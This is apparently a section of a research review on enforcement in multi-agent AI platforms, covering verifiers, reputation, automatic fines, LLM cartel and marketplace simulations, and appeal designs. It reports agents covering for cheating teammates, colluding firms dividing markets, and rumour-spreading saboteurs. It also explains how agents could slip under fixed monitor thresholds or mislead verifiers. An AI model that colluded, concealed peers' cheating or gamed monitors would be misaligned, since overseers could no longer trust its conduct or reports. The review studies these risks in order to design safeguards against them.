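Some models already seldom report a teammate's cheating. *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026) describes a randomised test of agents with cheating teammates. Only 29% of agents mentioned the cheating in their final report, and 31% did so when told to expect an auditor. Claude Opus mentioned it in at least 90% of reports and Claude Sonnet in 87%, while the other models did so in 20% or fewer. A platform that penalises mistaken reports could therefore lose many useful reports from some models and very few from others.

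Evidence on whether penalties deter AI agents is mixed. In *MemeEconomy* (2026), agents competing for popularity chose harmful content 63% of the time after losing a post to moderation and 35% of the time after a round without a removal. Part of that gap probably arose because agents that favoured harmful content tended to lose more posts. By contrast, in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), AI merchants held back from inventing product details when doing so lost them sales.

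Economists have studied the same trade-off among people. In *Whistleblower Rewards, False Reports, and Corporate Fraud*, Buccirossi, Immordino and Spagnolo (2017) model rewards for whistleblowers, penalties for fraudulent reports and court errors. When whistleblowers risk severe retaliation, they need larger rewards, which require tougher penalties for fraudulent reports. The scheme works only if courts are accurate enough. By the same reasoning, a platform that pays agents to monitor one another would need a better verifier before it could safely penalise rejected reports.

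### Unreliable checks and disposable identities

Every mechanism except Naive depends on the small verifier. Ye and Steinhardt compare the judge they use for evaluation with a more expensive one, but they do not report a similar test of the verifier. The verifier also has less information than the judge, which reads the agents' private reasoning as well as their actions. The simulations leave out the possibility that sophisticated abusers might learn to write reports that mislead the verifier.

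Language models may be worse at recognising honest reporters than dishonest ones. In *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One* (2026), three large models had to decide from a verified record whether a source of feedback was honest. They reliably caught dishonest sources but sometimes judged honest ones to be dishonest, and irrelevant details, such as which letter stood for "honest", affected the result. The models had to answer without reasoning aloud first, so a verifier allowed to do so might do better. If a platform's verifier had the same bias, Backfire would remove honest reporters and EscRepVote would slowly discount them.

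A platform without a verifier would have to trust the majority. In the simulations by Chard and colleagues, agents that gave all their peers the lowest rating caused almost no false positives while they were a minority. As their share approached half the population, nearly all honest agents ended up with bad reputations. In Ye and Steinhardt's simulations, half the agents are bad from the start, so reputation probably works there only because the verifier provides evidence that the bad agents cannot outvote.

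Reputation also depends on an agent keeping the same identity. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (2026) notes that operators can easily copy or modify agents, which makes it hard to hold them to a record. Fake identities already distort at least one reputation system. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) examined a public registry of AI agents on the Ethereum blockchain and found suspected fake feedback for 81% of the validly registered agents that offered a service. Most of the distortion it describes for these agents is inflated praise, but an operator could file false reports the same way.

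EscRepVote gives abusers with ruined reputations a reason to return under a new name. A newcomer starts with a reputation of 0.67 and can trigger a check alone, while an honest agent with four valid reports and one mistake has a reputation of 0.60 and cannot. A lower starting reputation would make returning less useful, but honest newcomers would then need support from other agents before the platform checked their reports.

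## Fixed and automatic penalties

An automatic penalty follows directly from the log, so it does not depend on agents being willing to report, as a platform does however well it weighs its reporters. Agents also cannot free-ride on others' punishment, because no agent pays to punish. Somebody still has to fund the monitor, which cost 3 points per player per round in the Hangzhou experiment.

A fixed fine is also a more credible threat, because it applies even when peers would dismiss the accusation. Peers who judge each accusation on its merits have reason to dismiss all of them once everyone complies, and a potential violator can count on that.

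The main objection is that a fixed fine also applies when the log is wrong, even if every agent on the platform knows it.

### What judgement adds

In the deterrence condition, F(d − f) ≥ g, the detection rate d and the false positive rate f of an automatic fine are simply those of the log. Peers who use their judgement change both rates. If they punish a share x of true accusations and a share y of false ones, the condition becomes

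F(xd − yf) ≥ g

Peers who know only what is in the log cannot tell true accusations from false ones, so x and y are equal and any leniency only weakens the penalty.

Peer judgement helps if peers have evidence that the automatic trigger does not use. In the earlier example, with a gain of 10 and a penalty of 12, a log that lists every violator but also 20% of compliant agents does not deter violations, because violating raises the expected penalty by only 9.6. If peers can consult a second record, and so dismiss half of the false accusations and only 5% of the true ones, the increase is 10.2, which exceeds the gain. A compliant agent's expected loss also falls from 2.4 to 1.2 per round. A designer who knew about the second record could get the same result by building it into the trigger. Peer judgement is therefore most useful for circumstances that nobody foresaw, such as an agent that withdraws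 tokens to repair the common service.

An automatic fine can also cause smaller losses overall than peers who judge carefully. If the log wrongly lists only 10% of compliant agents, all agents comply under the automatic fine, and each loses an average of 1.2 per round to mistaken fines. If peers instead reason by Bayes' rule, as in the earlier example, the violation rate settles at about 13% and they punish about 93% of accused agents. A compliant agent then loses 1.1 per round, only slightly less, but penalties on violators raise the average loss across all agents to about 2.4.

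This advantage disappears abruptly if the fine is slightly too small. With the 20% log and a fine of 12, every agent does better by violating, so they all violate and pay 12 every round. A designer who underestimates the false positive rate could set the fine too low and get this result.

### Two firms under an automatic regulator

*Institutional AI* tested automatic penalties on pairs of language-model firms that make the same two products. One firm makes the first product for 40 per unit and the second for 50, and the other firm has the opposite costs. Each round, the firms choose how much of each product to make, and the price of each product falls as their combined output rises (Cournot competition). They see past results but cannot talk to each other. Lin and colleagues reported in 2024 that models in this setting often divide the market, with each firm concentrating on the product it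 makes more cheaply.

Some pairs had no governance. Others read a ban on collusion, market division and restricting output, with no penalties. The rest faced an automatic regulator, which followed a public document listing every possible state of a firm and every permitted move between states.

| State | Consequence | How a firm leaves it |
|---|---|---|
| Active | None | By triggering a warning |
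| Warning | Public notice, no monetary penalty | The warning expires, or further signs of collusion lead to a fine |
| Fined | 35%, 75% or 100% of the round's profit, at least $200 | Clean rounds, a compliance credit, or suspension |
| Suspended | No production for a fixed period, such as five rounds | The suspension expires |
| Credited | A short period of rehabilitation | Return to Active |

A firm earns a credit after two rounds in which the market looks competitive again, and can use it to lower its fine by one level. The monitor is a program that uses no language model. It checks for firms that change output in the same direction at once, firms whose outputs stay unusually similar, products that one firm dominates, and firms that concentrate on one product.

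The researchers ran each regime 90 times with six pairings of GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They graded collusion from 0 (no evidence) to 4 (severe).

| Outcome | No governance | Written ban | Automatic penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean collusion grade | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Strong or severe collusion | 71% | 69% | 24% |
| Severe collusion | 50% | 44% | 6% |

Collusion was lower with automatic penalties in all six pairings. The written ban had little overall effect, and pairs of GPT-5 Mini firms averaged a higher grade with the ban than without it (3.60 versus 2.93).

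The regimes differed in feedback as well as penalties. Firms under the regulator received a notice every round with both firms' status and advice to "diversify across commodities", which may account for some of the improvement. A regime with the same notices but no fines would separate the two effects. *Institutional Red-Teaming* (2026) uses a similar design, keeping the task and the agents fixed and varying only the rule that allocates consequences.

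The grade also measures nearly the same things as the monitor. It depends on how much each firm specialises and how concentrated production of each product is, and the regulator penalises firms for both. The results show that firms moved away from the behaviour that triggered fines, but they are weaker evidence that consumers benefited.

### What the cartel experiment shows about false positives

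The researchers say that they set the thresholds to keep false positives low and accepted that the monitor would miss some collusion in early rounds. They do not report a false positive rate. The deterrence condition they use,

pS ≥ Δπ

compares the extra profit from collusion, Δπ, with the expected penalty S times the chance p that evidence triggers it. This is the earlier condition with the false positive rate set to zero. It leaves out how often competing firms pay fines too, and with them some of the reason to compete.

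The regulator issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions. It took some action in 81 of the 90 runs, so it must have acted in at least 34 of the 43 runs that showed only mild signs of collusion. The penalties may have stopped collusion early in those runs, or the firms may never have colluded much, and the totals fit either explanation. Testing the regulator on scripted firms that always choose the competitive quantities would settle the matter, since any fine against them would be a false positive.

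Even a correct reading of the market can lead to a questionable fine. With the demand and costs that Lin and colleagues used, each competing firm would make about 47 units of the product it makes more cheaply and 27 of the other, and both products would sell for about 63. They found that firms often settled on about 80 and 5 instead. This raises total output of each product from 73 to 85 units and lowers the price to about 57.5, while each firm still earns roughly 1,440 per round. The grading scale rates such a pair as severely collusive because each firm is so specialised, but customers pay less than they would under competition. A fine would therefore be correct if the rule bans market division, but mistaken if it bans restricting output.

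It can also be hard to attribute a violation to a particular firm. In one published notice, a GPT-5 Mini firm faces a penalty of 100% of its profits while its only competitor has a clear record, even though dividing a market takes two firms. The competitor may have restored its standing sooner, but a firm can also come to dominate a product simply because its rival stops making it.

### A marketplace under eight sets of rules

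*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) compared automatic fines with seven other arrangements. In its simulated market, 18 agents running on DeepSeek-V3 each produce one of three goods, at a cost of 1 per unit. An agent gains 3 from each unit it consumes of the other two goods and nothing from its own, so it has to trade. When a partner offers a swap, the agent can accept, refuse, or take the goods and deliver nothing. A fifth of all stock spoils each round, which discourages hoarding.

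The researchers prompted each agent to care only about its own total. Agents could trade with seven to nine neighbours, send messages, and see an accurate history of their dealings with each partner. After round 50, the researchers added four scripted "trolls" that cheated in every trade. The number of trolls rose to eight from round 101 and 16 from round 151, when they made up nearly half the market.

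The figures below are average utility per honest agent, added up over the rounds.

| Arrangement | How it works | Rounds 1–50 | Rounds 151–200 | All 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mediation | A neutral program carries out trades that both sides hand to it | 359 | 407 | 1,556 |
| Choice of partners | Agents cut links to cheats and request new ones | 339 | 336 | 1,352 |
| Automatic fines | A monitor warns, fines and suspends | 318 | 319 | 1,288 |
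| Communication only | Agents can warn one another | 318 | 283 | 1,209 |
| Contracts | An agent that breaks a signed contract pays its partner 6 | 271 | 287 | 1,130 |
| Public reputation | Everyone sees a score based on past trades | 283 | 256 | 1,105 |
| Complaints | An adjudicator checks accusations against a public ledger | 206 | 189 | 852 |
| Peer sanctions | An agent spends 1 to remove 3 from another | 189 | 160 | 685 |

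Automatic fines and communication alone did equally well until the trolls arrived. Fines then led by 79, or about 6.5% of the total. Suspensions may have helped by keeping trolls out of the market for three rounds at a time. The fines may also have deterred some ordinary agents from cheating, but they cannot have deterred the trolls, which cheat regardless.

The lead could also be chance, because Ng and Shen ran each arrangement only once, with a single model. A later test suggests how much totals can shift for unexpected reasons. When Ng and Shen replaced the scripted trolls with language-model saboteurs prompted to do harm, honest agents ended up 14% better off. They suggest that the saboteurs gave honest agents more opportunities to trade.

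### Why peer sanctions and complaints did so badly

Ng and Shen attribute the poor result of peer sanctions to second-order free-riding, in which agents leave punishment to others, but without a count of sanctions, the result does not show that this happened. If hardly any agents had punished, the market should have done about as well as with communication only. Instead, it was 129 behind after 50 rounds, before any troll had joined. Each unit spent on a sanction destroys 4 in total, so agents would have had to spend about 0.65 each per round to account for the gap, which would be frequent punishment. Agents may instead have traded less because they feared sanctions, or the run may have been unusual.

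Agents could also file a complaint for a fee of 1. If the adjudicator upheld it, the defendant lost 5 and the victim received 3. If not, the accuser paid a fine of 2 on top of the fee. Ng and Shen say the fee and the risk of a fine discouraged complaints, so cheats rarely faced a penalty. They did not test this explanation by removing the fee or the fine.

The payoffs make this explanation less convincing. A victim gains 2 from a successful complaint and loses 3 from a failed one, so filing is worthwhile if the chance of success is above 60%. With an accurate ledger, a victim who had lost goods should almost always have won. The charges would discourage bystanders, who pay the fee but receive no compensation, and perhaps victims who misunderstood the rules. Rare use also doesn't explain why the market was already 112 behind communication alone after 50 rounds. If nobody receives the fees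 and fines, every complaint removes 3 from the market whether it succeeds or fails. For complaints to account for the gap, agents would have had to file about three per round for every four agents.

Contracts also carry an automatic penalty, but agents still broke 708 (21%) of the 3,330 signed contracts that fell due. The penalty is fixed at 6, the value of two traded units, so an agent could gain more than the penalty by breaking a larger contract. Some breaches may have come from trolls or from agents that had run out of goods, but the penalty is the same whatever the reason for the breach.

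Mediation requires no evidence of violations because it prevents cheating. When both sides hand a trade to the program, it delivers both sets of goods. Agents used mediation for 58% of trades. The platform must be able to carry out the whole exchange, so mediation can enforce a swap of goods but not a vague norm such as fishing sustainably.

### Accurate counts that lead to wrongful fines

The automatic fines in this market follow a ladder that Ng and Shen adapted from the cartel experiment. A monitor flags an agent if any of the following is true:

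- The agent cheated in more than 40% of its trades over the last five rounds.
- It produced less than half the baseline amount for three rounds in a row.
- It completed fewer than two trades in the last five rounds.
- It cheated the same partner at least three times in five rounds.

A flagged agent first gets a warning, then fines of 2, 4 and 6, and finally a three-round suspension. It moves back down after two clean rounds.

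Only two of the four triggers involve cheating. The other two treat low activity as a sign of cheating, although an agent may be inactive because its neighbours refuse to trade. Suppose agent C's neighbours avoid it because of a false rumour. C completes one trade in five rounds, and the monitor flags it. Each unsold unit costs C 1 and begins to spoil, so C also has reason to produce less, which can set off another trigger. If the neighbours continue to avoid it, C pays 12 in fines and then loses the right to trade for three rounds. If the monitor counts those rounds, C returns with almost no recent trades and immediately risks another flag.

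The error in this case comes from using inactivity as a proxy for a violation. C did complete only one trade, as logged, so a more accurate log would not prevent the fine.

Dishonest agents could cause this kind of error on purpose. In the most damaging attack that Ng and Shen tested, saboteurs mentioned a real trade and added a claim that nobody could check, such as that a partner was saving its best offers for someone else. Trades between honest agents in rounds 51–100 fell from 1,912 to 1,367. The market used mediation in this test, so agents were not penalised for the lost trades. Under automatic fines, the same rumours could push honest agents below the minimum number of trades, and the platform would fine them.

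An agent can also cheat without setting off the triggers. If it makes ten trades in five rounds, it can cheat in four of the ten, provided that it cheats no partner more than twice. *Institutional AI* acknowledges that firms might similarly learn to game its own fixed thresholds.

Ng and Shen do not report which agents paid fines, so the number of wrongful fines is unknown. Average utility before the trolls arrived was no lower than with communication alone, which suggests that fines on honest agents were not a heavy burden overall. Honest agents' totals were also more equal than under mediation, with a Gini coefficient (0 when everyone has the same amount) of 0.068 compared with 0.221. But if one of 18 agents earned nothing and the rest earned equal amounts, the coefficient would still be only 0.056. A single agent that the monitor repeatedly fined could therefore be hard to detect from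 these figures.

A safer design would fine agents only for trades in which they took goods without delivering. Low activity could still prompt a check, since a check that finds nothing does little harm to a compliant agent.

### Returning the catch

A penalty can also repair the harm instead of adding to it. *Restitution Over Deterrence* places language-model agents in a shared fishery with one greedy outsider. Without formal enforcement, the fish stock fell to zero within two or three rounds despite social pressure. When a majority vote could immediately return the sanctioned agent's catch to the water, outcomes improved by a factor of 2.7 to 4.3 across four model families, with eight random seeds. Removing the outsider or returning the catch later worked less well. Two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.5, partly restrained the outsider through conversation alone.

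In this mechanism, the agents vote on whether to impose a penalty but cannot choose its size or form. The experiment therefore supports fixed penalties but not automatic detection. It also suggests that agents will sanction an obvious offender when they can act together. There was little doubt that the outsider emptying the lake was an offender, so we can infer little about how the agents would vote on weak evidence.

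Timing probably matters because fish reproduce. If the stock doubles each round, 40 fish returned at once become 80 by the next round, while 40 returned a round later are still 40. Removing the outsider prevents its next harvest but does not return the fish from its last one, so removal may come too late in a lake that can collapse in two rounds.

Restitution alone is a poor deterrent when detection is imperfect. In the shared pool from the first example, C gains 12 by withdrawing 20 tokens, and returning them removes exactly that gain. Because the penalty equals the gain, the deterrence condition holds only if the log lists every violator and no compliant agents. With any error, a selfish C does better to withdraw. The outsider in the fishery was adversarial, so undoing its harvest may have mattered more than deterring it.

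Voters can also gain from mistaken restitution. Suppose C complied, but the others vote to move 20 tokens from its savings into the pool. The pool grows to 100 tokens and pays each agent 40. C ends up 12 tokens worse off, while A, B and D each gain 8. This destroys no value, whereas the peer punishment in the earlier example destroyed 24 tokens. But the three agents who profit from the false accusation form a majority. One safeguard would be to send the tokens somewhere that does not benefit the voters whenever the evidence is in doubt, although the tokens would then not help restore a depleted stock.

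### What a platform can undo

In the same pool, an agent that cannot take part keeps its 20 tokens instead of earning 32, so each round of membership is worth 12 tokens. This makes it possible to compare how many tokens C would lose under different penalties if the log were wrong.

| Penalty | Loss to a compliant agent | Whether the platform can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Nothing directly | Yes, by deleting it |
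| Fine of 12 | 12 | Yes, with a refund |
| Returning 20 tokens to the pool | 12 | Yes, but the others must give up what they gained |
| Three-round suspension | 36 | It can pay compensation but cannot restore the rounds |
| Removal with ten rounds left | 120 | Only for the rounds that remain |

Removal is by far the strongest deterrent in the table, but wrongful removals accumulate. If a log wrongly lists 10% of compliant agents in each round and the platform removes every agent listed, only about 35% of agents that always comply will remain after ten rounds. If the platform instead fined each listed agent 12, all of the compliant agents would remain, having lost an average of 12 each.

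*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* includes a penalty even milder than a fine, which is to reject an agent's output and make it try again under stricter limits. A mistaken rejection wastes little more than computing time. This penalty would not deter an agent that can keep trying without losing anything, but it may be enough to stop a harmful action.

Another way to limit the damage is to start with a mild penalty and increase it only if the violations continue. The effect depends on how long an accusation counts. Suppose a monitor wrongly flags a compliant agent in 10% of rounds, independently each time, and a second flag turns a warning into a fine. If a warning lasts for six more rounds, the chance of another false flag is 47%. One published notice from the cartel experiment has a period of this length, with a firm in round 5 under review until round 11.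 If two clean rounds cancel the warning, as in the marketplace, the chance is 19%.

A penalty ladder protects agents much less against repeated errors. An agent that others avoid will trigger the low-activity flag round after round, and each flag will look like further evidence of bad conduct, so the platform will escalate to its harshest penalty. To avoid escalating too quickly, the cartel regulator refused 244 requests for suspension because the signs of coordination had not lasted long enough, and imposed only 12 suspensions. But persistence is good evidence of a violation only if the signal measures the violation itself.

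*Deliberative Curation* tries to separate faults from misconduct before applying escalating penalties. The platform treats errors that look random, such as badly formatted or duplicate submissions, as signs of a malfunction, and consistent bias as a sign of an attack. It quarantines a malfunctioning agent, whose votes then count for less and whose work waits longer for review, but the quarantine does not count towards harsher penalties. The agent's operator can repair it, and the usual escalating penalties apply if the fault lasts beyond a time limit. An attacker could add random errors to qualify for the milder treatment. The protocol's simulation of 100 agents never used these penalties, so there is no evidence yet on how well they work.

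### Automatic penalties with room for error

Some blockchains automatically penalise the computers that validate transactions. Each validator deposits money as security, and the network takes some of it, or "slashes" it, after a violation. Validators are not AI agents, but the designs of these penalties show ways to allow for mistakes.

According to *Canonical LST* (2026), the Tezos network's penalty for approving two conflicting blocks is small in an isolated case and much larger when many validators do it at the same time. This makes sense if an isolated violation is probably an accident and simultaneous violations suggest collusion. It would work badly for AI agents that run on the same model or rely on the same faulty log, because they would also make honest mistakes at the same time and receive the largest penalties.

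*TRUST* (2026), a proposal for auditing AI systems, penalises human auditors who vote against the consensus by taking a fixed sum with a probability that rises as their reputation falls. Suppose that probability runs from 10% for a perfect reputation to 90% for the worst. A careful auditor who errs 10% of the time keeps a reputation of about 0.9 and loses money on 1.8% of votes. One who guesses has a reputation of about 0.5 and loses money on 25% of votes. The guesser errs five times as often but pays about 14 times as often. Tying penalties to reputation therefore raises the ratio of deserved to mistaken penalties, which, as shown earlier, determines how much deterrence costs compliant agents. But it can also penalise an auditor who is right when the majority is wrong.

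A platform can also allow appeals. *Proof of Useful Attestation* (2026) proposes automatic slashing for validators that appear to be manipulating their reputation, although its detector can only estimate manipulation. A penalised validator can appeal, and a majority of the unpenalised validators can reverse the decision. The target false positive rate is below 1% per period. A compliant validator with an independent 1% risk in each period would still have a 63% chance of at least one wrongful penalty over 100 periods, so appeals might not be as rare as the proposal assumes.

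Allowing appeals gives peers some discretion again, but only to cancel penalties. Peers give up nothing to punish a violator, and the penalty stands if nobody acts. This removes the free-riding problem for punishment but creates a smaller one for appeals, since reviewing them takes effort and mainly benefits the accused. Too much leniency would weaken deterrence, just as it does when peers decide penalties from the start. Appeals also need evidence that the trigger did not use, since reviewers who see only the same faulty log would usually repeat its mistakes.
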